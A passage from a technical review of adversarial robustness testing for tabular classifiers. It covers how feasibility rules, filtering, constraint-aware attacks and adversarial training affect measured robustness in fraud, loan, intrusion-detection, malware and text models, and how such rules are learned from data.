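| Online payments | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Simulated payments | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| Card payments without rules | 0 | Not tested | Not tested |

Filtering out invalid examples would have left almost no successful attacks on the loan data. Enforcing the rules and freezing features produced about 765 times as many valid successes. The test split holds about 26,800 loans, so if the attack covered all of them, the rate of valid successes rose from about 1 in 7,200 to more than 1 in 10. These counts include any change of prediction, so some of the 2,832.3 valid successes may be good loans that the network now rejects, which no applicant would want.

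PR-AUC alone would not show the full effect of how invalid examples are treated. The loan model's PR-AUC is 0.105 whether the attack ignores the domain constraints, enforces them, or enforces them and also freezes features. With a default rate of 20%, the worst possible ranking scores about 0.11, so all three attacks had already reduced PR-AUC to its minimum.

The filtered scores are also easy to misread. On the online and simulated payments, no altered record passed the check, yet the filtered scores equal the scores without an attack. PR-AUC can't be computed on an empty set of records, so the benchmark seems to have restored the original record whenever the check rejected an altered one. Zeng and colleagues warn that a filtered score measures how many of an attack's outputs a check can remove, not the model's robustness.

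The card payments without rules serve as a control. Filtering changed nothing there, as expected, because a check with no rules can't reject anything. This result confirms that the code works but adds no evidence about fraud models. The dataset is also a weak test of robustness because its test split has only about ten frauds. The scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.262 under attack.

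### What freezing features changed

Freezing features raised the number of valid successes on the loans from 2,071.0 to 2,832.3, even though it gives the attacker fewer options. When the attack enforced only the instalment formula, about 73% of its successes obeyed all the rules, which implies about 2,830 successes in total. Freezing features hardly changed that total but made every success valid. The difference probably comes from other rules, such as the rule that open accounts can't exceed total accounts. The instalment repair didn't enforce those rules, but an attacker who can't change either count can't make the two inconsistent.

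On the online payments, freezing had the opposite effect. Valid successes fell from 93.7 to 4.3, and the network's PR-AUC returned almost to its level without an attack. Ignoring the rules and the attacker's limits had greatly overstated the danger, giving a score of 0.075 instead of 0.412.

Zeng and colleagues attribute the contrast to how much the features an attacker can change overlap with the features the model relies on. Loan applicants can change several influential features. In the online payments data, much of the evidence the model uses comes from fields that a fraudster can't edit, at least under the researchers' conservative choice of which fields to freeze.

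The counts are also hard to compare without a denominator. The attack had 17.0 valid successes on the simulated payments and thousands on the loans, but the payments test split has only about 156 frauds. If all 17 successes were frauds, the attack would have hidden about 11% of the frauds in that split.

### Model rankings and a failed defence

The choice of procedure can also change which model looks best. The benchmark used Square Attack to compare all three model families. The table gives PR-AUC, so a higher number means a more robust model.

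| Data | Neural network, rules ignored | XGBoost, rules ignored | Ensemble, rules ignored | Neural network, filtered | XGBoost, filtered | Ensemble, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments | 0.109 | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.432 | 0.548 | 0.516 |
| Loans | 0.121 | 0.179 | 0.139 | 0.305 | 0.360 | 0.367 |
| Simulated payments | 0.003 | 0.109 | 0.074 | 0.625 | 0.678 | 0.507 |

On the online payments, filtering moves XGBoost from last place to first and the neural network from first to last. On the loans, the ensemble overtakes XGBoost. XGBoost stays first on the simulated payments, but the other two models swap places. On the card payments without rules, the order is the same under both procedures.

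The neural network's filtered scores are all within 0.003 of its scores without an attack, so the filtered ranking may mostly reflect how well the models perform when nobody attacks them. The researchers didn't run Square Attack with the rules enforced, so neither ranking shows which model would do best against an attacker who respects them. A bank that chose the ensemble over the neural network because of filtered scores would have picked the model that did worse in a separate test, which enforced the rules and froze features. In that test, the ensemble scored 0.030 on the online payments and the neural network scored 0.412.

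A weak attack can produce a misleading robustness score even when no domain rules apply. On the card payments without rules, XGBoost scored 0.774 against Square Attack but 0.002 against HopSkipJump. The scores are not strictly comparable, because HopSkipJump looks for the nearest record that changes the decision instead of searching within a fixed budget, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the Square Attack score.

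The benchmark also tested z-score clipping as a defence. Any numerical value more than three standard deviations from its training average is moved back to that limit before the value reaches the model. With rules enforced and features frozen, clipping left the loan score at 0.105 but lowered the online payments score from 0.412 to 0.367 and the simulated payments score from 0.501 to 0.326. On the card payments without rules, clipping lowered the score from 0.598 to 0.572.

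This failure occurs partly because the attack is small. A change of 0.1 standard deviations rarely pushes a value past three standard deviations, so clipping rarely undoes the attacker's changes. It mostly alters values that were already extreme, such as unusually large payments, which may be among the model's best signs of fraud.

### Discounting instead of discarding

Silva and colleagues give unrealistic examples less weight instead of removing them. Their tool, AURORA, measures how far the altered records lie from the originals and adds penalties for invalid categories. It then multiplies the attack's success rate by a factor that shrinks as the distance grows. They tested it on a tree-based classifier with 1,000 network records and four features.

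HopSkipJump changed the classifier's prediction for 81.8% of the records when it did not enforce the rules. Its examples lay at a typical distance of 147, beyond the threshold of about 4, so each success counted as about 1/700 of a success and the adjusted rate was 0.12%. When the researchers corrected the categories and whole numbers after the attack, HopSkipJump changed 42.9% of predictions, and those examples counted in full.

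AURORA also combines several measures into a score from 0 to 100, where 100 is the most robust.

| Attacks | Average over all attacks | Strongest attack only |
|---|---|---|
| Designed without rules for tabular data | 83 | 73 |
| Adapted to tabular data | 65 | 13 |

AURORA labels a score of 83 "very robust" and a score of 13 "not robust". The 13 comes from A2PM, an attack built for tabular data, which changed 89.2% of predictions. The gap between 73 and 13 therefore reflects both a stronger attack and the rules. Silva and colleagues use the high scores to illustrate how a user can misjudge a model by testing it with unsuitable attacks.

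The score of 73 is also inconsistent, because it averages three measures but discounts invalid examples in only two of them. The third, the relative loss of accuracy, still counts those examples in full and accounts for nearly all of the 27 points lost. If the discount had applied to all three, the model would have scored close to 100.

### When invalid examples give nearly the right score

A high share of invalid examples doesn't prove that a score is wrong. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* tested four intrusion detectors on samples from 1.7 million cleaned network flows, each a summary of one connection. The attacker could change 42 of the 82 features, mainly those describing what its own machine sent and when. The features describing the victim's replies and the protocol flags stayed fixed.

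The attacks already rounded values that had to be whole numbers, kept values within the training range and put each minimum, mean and maximum in order. The violation rates were still 74% to 93% because these corrections did not enforce formulas such as bytes per second equals total bytes divided by duration. The study then repeated most of the attacks, recalculating the features in all eight formulas after every step. The table gives the percentage of malicious flows that each detector still caught, with its alarm threshold set to flag about 1% of harmless traffic.

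| Detector | Budget up to 0.2, formulas ignored | Budget up to 0.2, formulas enforced | Budget 0.5, formulas ignored | Budget 0.5, formulas enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| XGBoost | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| Convolutional network | 90.9 | 94.3 | 18.7 | 20.7 |
| FT-Transformer | 94.6 | 93.2 | 66.7 | 65.6 |

A budget of 0.2 lets the attacker roughly double a typical feature, and a budget of 0.5 allows a fivefold change. The figures for the 0.2 budget come from the strongest of several attacks, including PGD. The figures for the 0.5 budget come from SimBA, which tries raising and lowering one feature at a time and keeps any change that makes the flow look less suspicious.

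Enforcing the formulas did not systematically weaken the attacks. None of the differences at the larger budget was statistically significant, although five runs per detector could easily miss a small effect. Filtering would have removed at least 74% of the altered flows. Counting those as caught would have raised the convolutional network's detection rate at the larger budget to at least 74%, compared with 20.7% under the attack that kept the formulas intact.

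The results on Lending Club loans are consistent with this, since PR-AUC fell to 0.105 with or without the instalment formula. If a model doesn't rely on mismatches between features, an attacker loses little by removing them.

Repairing invalid examples can help an attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* reports attacks on three kinds of classifier, on three tabular datasets at three budgets, using CaFA, Ben-Tov and colleagues' constraint-aware attack. The researchers measured accuracy after the search and again after projecting the examples onto the rules. Accuracy was lower after the projection in all 27 cases, by 3.6 to 21.3 percentage points. The projection changes the record further, so some of the extra errors may come from the greater total change.

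### An exact search on tree models

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* used an exact search to test whether the random forest and XGBoost had high detection rates only because the attacks were poor. A decision tree gives the same output for every record that ends in the same leaf, so the choice of leaf can be written as variables that are either 0 or 1. A solver then looks for a permitted change that would bring the combined score below the alarm threshold. If it proves that no such change exists, the flow is certified as safe from every attack within the budget.

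The study ran this search on up to 200 flows per attack family in each of five runs. At a budget of 0.2, the solver certified that the random forest would catch at least 99.8% of the flows and XGBoost 100.0% (rounded). At 0.5, the certified rates were 98.8% and 99.3%. Across all the searches, the solver found 55 flows that evaded detection and left 49 undecided.

The exact search enforced the limits on mutable features, required whole numbers, and kept the minimum, mean and maximum in order, but it did not enforce the eight formulas. The certificates still hold because adding the formulas would only shrink the set of flows available to the attacker. A test that ignores some rules can therefore establish safety if its search is exhaustive, but PGD does not search exhaustively.

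The researcher suggests that the tree-based models rely on features the attacker can't change, such as the victim's replies, but did not test this. The certificates also don't cover attacks unlike those in the training data. When the researcher removed one family of attacks from training and tested the detectors on it, the random forest caught 76.2% of the flows on average, XGBoost 40.2%, and the FT-Transformer 22.8%, despite the FT-Transformer's robustness score of 94.6%. The researcher therefore recommends reporting robustness scores separately from detection rates on unseen attacks.

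### How papers word untested claims

Some papers treat the perturbation budget as a guarantee of validity. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026) write that limiting the change to each feature maintains the "semantic validity of network traffic". In the audit of network flows, however, most altered flows broke the formulas even at the smallest budget, so the claim does not hold in general.

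Other papers base deployment advice on attacks that ignored domain constraints. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) report that a random forest's accuracy fell from 99.98% to 26.8% at a budget of 0.01. They attribute the drop to the way trees split data at thresholds, and they recommend convolutional networks for real systems. But they acknowledge in their limitations that all their attacks produce "broken network packet samples".

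The exact search found the opposite pattern, with tree models more robust than neural networks. The two studies used different data and scales, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Raj and colleagues also included a flow's identifier, port numbers and timestamp among the model's inputs and reported no limits on which features the attack could change. The forest's accuracy of 26.8% is almost exactly the share of harmless traffic in the test set, as it would be if the forest had labelled nearly everything harmless. This may be because the forest relied on exact values that any small change destroys. If so, the result would be weak evidence of what a real attacker could do to a forest trained without the identifier, port numbers and timestamp.

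A paper can also acknowledge invalid examples but misjudge the direction of the error. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* admits that some of its records are impossible, yet calls its robustness values "conservative upper bounds on realistic adversarial difficulty". Invalid examples would make the values too low, because the model looks weaker than it is under the domain constraints, while weak attacks make them too high. On the phishing data, XGBoost scored 0.980 against one attack and 0.362 against another, so the measured values are not reliable bounds in either direction.

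Limiting the attacker to certain features supports a narrower claim. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) attacks Lending Club models only through "applicant-mutable features", to reflect how applicants might misreport information. The term describes which features the attacker can change, but not whether the altered values still agree with the rest of the loan record.

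The wording in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* fits its evidence better. The researchers allowed the attack to change every feature and enforced no rules linking the features. They call the result "model-space vulnerability" and say it doesn't show that every altered record could be real traffic.

They also compared the attack with random noise of the same size. For one model, TabICL, the attack's success rate was 35.1 percentage points higher than the noise's at a budget of 0.05, but only 0.6 points higher at 0.50. At the larger budget, the model failed under almost any change, so a high success rate was no longer evidence that the attack was much better than noise.

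### What a robustness report should state

Zeng and colleagues recommend reporting five measures together: performance without an attack, performance under attack, the share of all altered records that are feasible, the number of feasible successes, and the share of successes that are feasible. A reader also needs to know how the researchers obtained them. A useful report would state:

- Every rule in the check, and the percentage of genuine records that satisfy all of them.
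- The tolerance for each equation, and whether the program rounds values before checking them.
- Which features the attacker can change, and why. If the choice is uncertain, the report should give results for more than one set.
- The denominator. This includes whether the attack covered all records or only those an attacker would want to disguise, whether it left out records the model already misclassified, and how rejected examples count.
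- The number of feasible successes, alongside the total number of successes. A percentage alone can hide a very small sample.
- The result of at least one constraint-aware attack with the same budget, including its number of steps or queries. Tree models need an attack that works without gradients, or an exact search.

A report on the 100 records at the start of this section could state the main result in two sentences: "PGD fooled the model on all 100 records, but only 18 of its examples obeyed the rules. A constraint-aware attack with the same budget found valid examples for 90 of them." Researchers who had run only PGD could still report the 18 valid examples, as long as they added that they had not tested a constraint-aware attack.

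## Training models on infeasible adversarial examples

Adversarial training changes the model itself, whereas a feasibility check only rejects invalid inputs. During training, a program alters records to fool the current version of the model, gives each altered record the original's correct label, and adjusts the model to predict that label. If a loan ended in default, its altered copy keeps the label "default", even if PGD has given it an impossible instalment.

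In the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, training looks for the model parameters θ that minimise

average over training records of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where x is a record, y is its correct label, L is the loss, and δ is any change within the perturbation budget. PGD approximates the maximum inside the brackets. Each adjustment to θ can create new weaknesses, so the program generates fresh attacks throughout training. This takes roughly eight to ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

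Some versions of adversarial training take less computation. Adversarial retraining generates the examples once, adds them to the training data and trains the model again. It also works for models without gradients, such as random forests. Adversarial fine-tuning starts with ordinary training and uses adversarial examples only in the later passes through the data.

Realistic attacks can make any of these methods slow. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, PGD took 0.002 seconds to produce a malware example, while an attack that edits real Windows programs took 45.3 seconds. At those speeds, 1,500 examples take three seconds with PGD and about 19 hours with the realistic attack. For botnet traffic, the realistic attack took only eight times as long as PGD. Someone also has to design the realistic attack, so a defender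 would save a lot of time and work if infeasible examples worked just as well.

### Why impossible examples might or might not help

The case for training on infeasible adversarial examples is that a model that resists every input in the ball B also resists the feasible inputs in B, so the defender doesn't need to know the domain constraints.

Training on PGD examples doesn't guarantee protection against feasible attacks, because the model learns only from the points that PGD finds. For example, if an attacker can change a loan's amount and instalment, PGD may raise the amount and lower the instalment, whereas a valid attack has to raise both. Learning to classify the first change correctly doesn't necessarily protect the model against the second. If the training program keeps generating new attacks, PGD may switch to raising both once the first change stops working. This can't happen with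 a single round of retraining.

Training a model to resist impossible inputs can also make it rely less on useful information. A high instalment for a given amount indicates a high interest rate or a short term. An attacker who can't change the rate or the term can't change the instalment for a given amount and still have a valid loan, so the model could safely rely on this relationship. But PGD changes the instalment without regard to the amount, rate or term, and training on its examples teaches the model to give the relationship less weight.

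Finally, the argument covers only attacks inside the ball. An attacker who adds code to a malicious program may change its features by far more than the budget used in training.

### Text: partial protection

In three domains, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared training on realistic attacks with training on unrealistic ones that take less compute. In each domain, they trained one model on each kind of attack, using the same number of examples, and tested both against a realistic attack.

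For text, the attack that took little compute was DeepWordBug, which changes letters in influential words, turning "poorly" into "pKorly". The realistic attacks, TextFooler and PWWS, replace words with synonyms. TextFooler can still produce awkward phrases such as "faintly executed comedy", but a proofreading program caught only 7.31% of its successful examples, compared with 87.4% of DeepWordBug's.

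The researchers fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on film reviews, tweets and news articles. They trained it for one ordinary pass through the data, then four adversarial passes. The table gives robust accuracy against each realistic attack.

| Data and test attack | No adversarial training | Trained on DeepWordBug | Trained on TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
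| Film reviews, PWWS | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Tweets, TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Tweets, PWWS | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| News, TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| News, PWWS | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |

The PWWS results are the fairer comparison because neither model had trained on that attack. Against PWWS, training on DeepWordBug produced 36% to 56% of the improvement that training on TextFooler did. Extending DeepWordBug training to 20 passes never closed the gap. Even the models trained on TextFooler misclassified more than half of the attacked texts.

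### Botnet traffic: full protection against one attack

For botnet traffic, the researchers used PGD as the low-computation attack and FENCE as the realistic one. FENCE recalculates linked traffic features as it searches, and all of its examples obeyed the domain rules, unlike PGD's. The researchers trained neural networks on traffic from three botnets, generating new attacks during each of ten passes through the data.

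| Botnet | Robust accuracy against FENCE, no adversarial training | Trained on PGD | Trained on FENCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |

The paper's text gives slightly different figures, including gains of 96% for PGD training and 95.3% for FENCE training, but in both versions PGD did at least as well. PGD training also reduced ordinary performance less. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the Virut detector scored 79.96 without adversarial training, 78.75 after PGD training and 71.91 after FENCE training.

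The 100% scores apply only to FENCE, a gradient-based attack. Long evolutionary searches have defeated botnet models that gradient attacks could not, and Dyrmishi and colleagues did not run one against their botnet detectors. The scores therefore don't establish that no feasible attack would work.

### Malware: almost no protection

The malware experiment used a random forest with 24,222 input features. The realistic attack, AIMED, edits Windows programs and runs each one in an isolated environment to confirm that it still works. The researchers altered 1,500 malicious programs with each of four attacks and retrained the forest once on the results. They ran one of the four, the evolutionary search MoEvA2, with and without the domain rules.

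| Training attack | Examples that obeyed the written rules | Robust accuracy against AIMED |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 76.3% |
| PGD | 0% | 76.8% |
| MoEvA2 without rules | 2% | 75.4% |
| MoEvA2 with rules | 100% | 75.8% |
| AIMED | 100% | 95.2% |

Increasing the number of examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference to the three attacks that need less computation. Infeasibility can't be the whole explanation, because MoEvA2's examples were feasible, in that they satisfied every written rule, and still didn't help. Satisfying those rules doesn't guarantee that an example is realisable.

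In *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022), Android malware detectors retrained on feature-space attacks did not become highly robust to attacks on real apps. Retraining on altered apps sometimes protected against other attacks that modify the same part of the app. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) argues for generating training attacks directly on programs, partly because edits to a program have side effects on its features.

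Training on realistic adversarial examples has limits too. *Phantomware* (2026) points out that a search for working adversarial variants of a malware sample may find none, so the defender has no variants of that sample to train on. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that protection varied greatly depending on which realistic attack was used in training, and that it weakened as attackers gained new kinds of modification.

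### Why the three answers differed

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by comparing where the low-compute and realistic attacks moved each example. They used cosine similarity to compare the directions of the changes, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means a right angle. They also measured how far each attack moved an example, as a multiple of the distance to the nearest genuine example that the model correctly placed in the attacker's target class.

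| Data | Cosine similarity | Distance, cheap attack | Distance, realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Neris botnet | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Rbot botnet | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Virut botnet | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Malware, with PGD as the cheap attack | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

For malware, AIMED moved programs about 2,000 times as far as PGD did, and in a different direction, so the argument that the ball contains the feasible attacks did not apply. AIMED changed many features that record which functions a program imports, whereas MoEvA2 mainly changed features that record how often each byte value occurs.

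These two measures don't explain why training on infeasible examples worked so much better for botnet detection than for text. The cosine similarities are about the same, and the distances match more closely for text than for two of the three botnets. The features that the attacks changed and the spread of their examples offer a better explanation. On the Neris traffic, PGD and FENCE both made their largest change to the number of bytes sent through port 443, so a network that relied less on that number would probably resist both. For text, TextFooler's examples were more spread out in the model's internal representation than DeepWordBug's, by 72% for positive film reviews, so many of them lay in areas that DeepWordBug never reached.

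The training methods also differed. The botnet networks were trained on new attacks throughout, but the forest was retrained on a fixed set. Forests have no gradients, so the researchers created the PGD examples by attacking a separate neural network, and these may not have targeted the forest's own weaknesses. Retraining on a fixed set can work, as the AIMED result shows. However, the forest experiment doesn't rule out that larger impossible changes, aimed at the forest itself, would have helped.

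### Fraud and loan models

Zeng and colleagues trained FraudBench's neural network on examples from CAPGD. They then attacked it with CAPGD again, enforcing the rules and freezing features on the three datasets that have rules. The table gives PR-AUC, where higher is better.

| Data | No defence, no attack | No defence, under attack | Adversarially trained, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 |
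| Online payments | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 |
| Simulated payments | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 |
| Card payments without rules | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.580 |

The improvement on the loan data is large, but the paper doesn't specify whether the training examples had to obey the rules. If they came from CAPGD without rules, as in the benchmark's basic attack, only about 0.1% of them would have been feasible, and the result would be good evidence that training on impossible examples can help.

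The loan score is also surprisingly high, since the adversarially trained network did slightly better under attack than the undefended network did without one. Training may have improved the network's ranking of ordinary loans, or it may have made the gradients less useful to a ten-step attack without removing the weaknesses. MoEvA2, an evolutionary search, could help distinguish these explanations, but Zeng and colleagues leave tests with it to future work.

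### Weak training attacks

Feasible training examples can also give poor protection if they come from a weak attack. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues retrained a loan network on feasible examples from either C-PGD or MoEvA2, using the same number of examples made from the same original loans. MoEvA2's success rate fell from 97.48% to 94.90% after retraining on C-PGD examples and to 85.20% after retraining on MoEvA2 examples. (The 82.0% reported earlier for the same defence came from a larger training set.) Retraining on MoEvA2 examples worked far better for the botnet network, where it cut the attack's success rate to 0.80%.

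*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* found a more extreme case. Such a model makes predictions using labelled examples, called its context. The researchers replaced records in the context with adversarial versions that kept their correct labels, rather than adjusting the model's parameters. They generated these versions with either CAPGD alone or CAA, which adds an evolutionary search. The table shows robust accuracy for one of the models, TabPFNv2.

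| Data | Adversarial examples in the context | Attacked with CAPGD | Attacked with CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | None | 22.4% | 9.0% |
| Loans | From CAPGD | 42.0% | 14.7% |
| Loans | From CAA | 49.3% | 41.2% |
| Phishing | None | 47.6% | 25.2% |
| Phishing | From CAPGD | 94.7% | 25.9% |
| Phishing | From CAA | 96.1% | 69.4% |

On the phishing data, training with CAPGD examples made the model look almost completely robust to CAPGD but gave it practically no extra protection against CAA. A defender who trained and tested with the same gradient attack would not have noticed that the model was still vulnerable to CAA. Adjusting the model's parameters was less effective than changing its context. On the loan data, adjusting the parameters raised robust accuracy against CAA to only 12.0%, even when the training used CAA examples.

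### When training damages the model

The effect of adversarial training also depends on the kind of model. In *TabularBench*, Simonetto and colleagues trained five kinds of neural network and attacked them with CAA. The table gives the results for loans that ended in default.

| Model | Accuracy without attack: ordinary training | Adversarial training | Robust accuracy: ordinary training | Adversarial training |
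|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 73.9% | 7.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 69.5% | 0.0% | 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 65.5% | 2.4% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 15.6% | 53.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Adversarial training made TabTransformer and RLN much more robust without reducing their accuracy on unaltered defaults. STG had been the most robust model, but afterward it missed most defaults even without an attack. TabNet predicted repayment for every loan, and its accuracy over all loans was still 79.9% because about four in five were repaid.

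Adversarial training can also raise robust accuracy while making a model less useful. On the phishing data, it raised TabNet's robust accuracy from 11.0% to 91.8%. But this measure covers only phishing pages, and the trained model also flagged about 59% of legitimate pages as phishing. Its accuracy over all pages fell from 94.6% to 70.0%. Attackers have difficulty evading a model that flags most pages, but few websites or browsers could use one.

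The benchmark compares models' resistance to feasible and infeasible attacks, but not the effects of training on each kind of example. After ordinary training, robustness to attacks that ignored the domain constraints was unrelated to robustness to attacks that obeyed them. After adversarial training with added synthetic records, the two rose together for TabTransformer, STG and VIME, but not for RLN or TabNet. A defender therefore can't assume that a model trained to resist infeasible inputs will also resist feasible ones, and has to test it with a constraint-aware attack.

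## Where the rules come from and what they miss

A set of rules can mistakenly accept an input that could not exist or reject one that is genuine. Sheatsley and colleagues call a rule set sound if everything it accepts is possible, and complete if it accepts everything that is possible. Either property is easy to achieve alone. An empty rule set is complete because it rejects nothing, and a rule set that rejects every input is sound.

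| Error | Effect on a feasibility check | Effect on a robustness test |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts impossible inputs | Attackers who can submit feature values directly get more of them through | The test counts attacks that nobody could carry out, so the model looks weaker than it is |
| Rejects genuine inputs | Honest applicants and harmless traffic fail the check | The test discards attacks that would work, so the model looks stronger than it is |

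Poor rules can greatly distort an attack's measured success rate. Ben-Tov and colleagues ran their constraint-aware attack, CaFA, on the bank client data several times, changing only the rules. They scored each rule set from 0 to 100 on a measure that combines soundness and completeness. The attack found valid adversarial examples for about 78% of records under a set that scored 13, and for about 30% under a set that scored about 80. The true figure could be higher than 30%, because the better set also rejects 11.7% of genuine records and may have excluded some attacks that would work.

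### Definitions, experts and data

Some rules follow from how the features are defined. A web address can't contain more digits than characters, and a loan with equal monthly payments has to satisfy the instalment formula. These rules are the most reliable because they also hold for records not yet collected, but genuine records sometimes break them. Ben-Tov and colleagues required that a web page's share of empty links and its share of links to other sites add up to no more than 100%, but 0.1% of the pages in their data broke this rule, perhaps because of rounding or because the extraction program counted some links twice. A definition can also be too narrow. For example, the instalment formula would reject an interest-only loan.

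Experts can add rules that come from experience. Sheatsley and colleagues give the example of a network packet that tries to open a connection from a machine to itself, with the same address and port at both ends. Such packets never receive a reply. But a person can mistake a pattern in one dataset for a general rule. One of the four handwritten rules for the bank data is that administrative staff have a secondary education. Ben-Tov and colleagues report that every record satisfied this rule, but administrative staff can have university degrees.

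Writing rules by hand takes time and domain knowledge, but it is still the usual method. Of the 53 studies in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, 14 used handwritten rules for how features relate and five used automatically extracted ones.

Learning rules from data takes less expert time, but the learned rules describe the dataset, which may differ from what is possible. For example, Sheatsley and colleagues found a learned rule that connections to a particular service with certain errors are spread across many destination machines. Almost all the records with this pattern came from probes, attacks that scan a network for available services. A new kind of attack could break the rule with valid traffic.

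### Valiant's algorithm

Sheatsley and colleagues learned their rules with an algorithm by Leslie Valiant. The algorithm starts with every rule of a certain form, then goes through the genuine records one at a time and deletes each rule that a record breaks, leaving only the rules that every record satisfies.

Their smallest example has two true-or-false features, x₁ and x₂, which gives four candidate rules. The dataset contains two records, one with both features false and the other with both true.

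| Candidate rule | Record 1: false, false | Record 2: true, true |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ is true or x₂ is true | Breaks the rule | Satisfies it |
| x₁ is true or x₂ is false | Satisfies it | Satisfies it |
| x₁ is false or x₂ is true | Satisfies it | Satisfies it |
| x₁ is false or x₂ is false | Satisfies it | Breaks the rule |

Each record eliminates one rule. Together, the two remaining rules require x₁ and x₂ to be equal, so a check based on them would reject any record in which the two features differ. That is correct if the features are always equal in reality. If they sometimes differ but the dataset contains no such record, the check will reject genuine inputs.

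The algorithm needs no examples of invalid records, which most datasets lack. However, a single faulty record can make it discard a correct rule. If a typing error had added a record with x₁ true and x₂ false, the algorithm would have discarded the third rule, however many correct records supported it.

### Memorising and generalising

For features with more than two values, each candidate rule has a set of values for every feature. A record satisfies the rule if at least one of its values is in the corresponding set. The size of these sets, k, determines how strict the learned rules are.

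Sheatsley and colleagues illustrate this with two features, one with the values A to D and the other 1 to 4. The dataset contains four of the 16 possible combinations: A4, B4, C4 and D1.

| Set size k | Combinations accepted | Accepted but not in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | D2, D3, D4 |
| 2 | 5 | D4 |
| 3 | 4 | None |

When k is 1, the only rule left is that the first feature is D or the second is 4. When k is 3, the rules accept only the four known records. An attacker could then submit only exact copies of those records, so an attack would work only where the model already misclassifies one of them. But the check would also reject every genuine record with a new combination of values. The four records don't show whether D2, D3 and D4 are possible, so the data alone can't determine which k is right.

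Sheatsley and colleagues used k = 1 in their experiments because it gives the attacker the most freedom. They also proved that as k increases, the rules still reject every input they rejected before and may reject more. A model that withstands attack at k = 1 would therefore withstand it at higher values of k.

The drawback is that the rules are very weak. With k = 1, each rule names one value per feature and rejects a record only if it differs from the rule on every feature. Such rules can fail to express even a simple fact about networks. Suppose the data cover two protocols, TCP and UDP, and three services. SSH runs only over TCP, NTP (which synchronises clocks) runs only over UDP, and DNS (which looks up internet addresses) can use either. The correct rule for SSH is "the protocol is TCP, or the service is DNS or NTP", which needs a set of two services. Only six rules are possible with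 k = 1, and each would reject at least one of the four valid combinations of protocol and service, so none is kept and the check would accept SSH over UDP.

Larger sets quickly become impractical. Ten features with four values each give about a million candidate rules when each set holds one value (k = 1), but about 289 billion when a set can hold up to three. Ben-Tov and colleagues describe the stricter settings as intractable for this reason.

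### When the data change

Genuine records change over time, so rules learned from old data can start to reject them. Sheatsley and colleagues learned 5,874 rules from the network training records alone, but only 5,330 when they included the test records. The test records must have contradicted 544 of the original rules, although only 401 of those records (1.7%) broke any rule.

The algorithm can delete outdated rules simply by processing new records, but restoring a rule is harder. Suppose a service used to run over both TCP and UDP but no longer supports UDP. Old records have already eliminated the rule that the service requires TCP, and new records can't bring it back. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest keeping a list of the rules that each record eliminated. When an expert decides that a record is out of date, the program can restore the rules it eliminated, except any that another record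 also contradicts.

They also suggest treating a rise in violations as a sign that traffic patterns have changed. But an attack can cause the same rise, so someone has to look at the rejected records before using them to update the rules. If the program learned from every incoming record automatically, an attacker could delete rules by submitting impossible records that violate them.

### CaFA's rules and solver

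CaFA uses denial constraints, which rule out certain combinations of comparisons between two records. For example, if two loans have the same rate and term, the larger loan cannot have the smaller instalment.

The program checks a new record by comparing it with a stored genuine one. Suppose the stored loan is for $10,000 with an instalment of $329.29, and the new record is the altered loan from the worked example, which is for $10,500 at the same rate and term with a stated instalment of $315. The altered loan is larger but has a smaller instalment, so it breaks the rule. If the attacker had left the instalment at its original $332.14, the loan would have passed, even though that instalment is $13.61 too low. The rule requires only that the larger loan have the larger instalment, which is much weaker than the exact formula.

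Up to 1% of the training records may break each constraint. CaFA ranks the constraints, favouring those that are short, well supported by the data and rarely broken. In most of the experiments, it paired each constraint it kept with a single stored record.

Rules about data types don't have to be learned, because whoever designed the features already knows which ones are whole numbers or categories. CaFA enforces the two kinds of rule at different stages:

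1. TabPGD, the version of PGD that keeps every count and category valid, alters the record until the model gives a wrong answer. To choose a category, it adds up the gradients from all the steps so far and selects the option with the largest total, so many small pushes can eventually switch TCP to UDP.
2. An optional stage repeats the attack with fewer and fewer features.
3. If the result breaks a denial constraint, a solver looks for a nearby record that satisfies all of them. It may change only some of the features, starting with those whose current values satisfy the fewest constraints. CaFA looks for the smallest number of features that makes a repair possible, up to half of them.

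The solver doesn't use the model, so a repaired record may no longer be adversarial. The table gives the percentage of records before and after this repair, without the optional stage.

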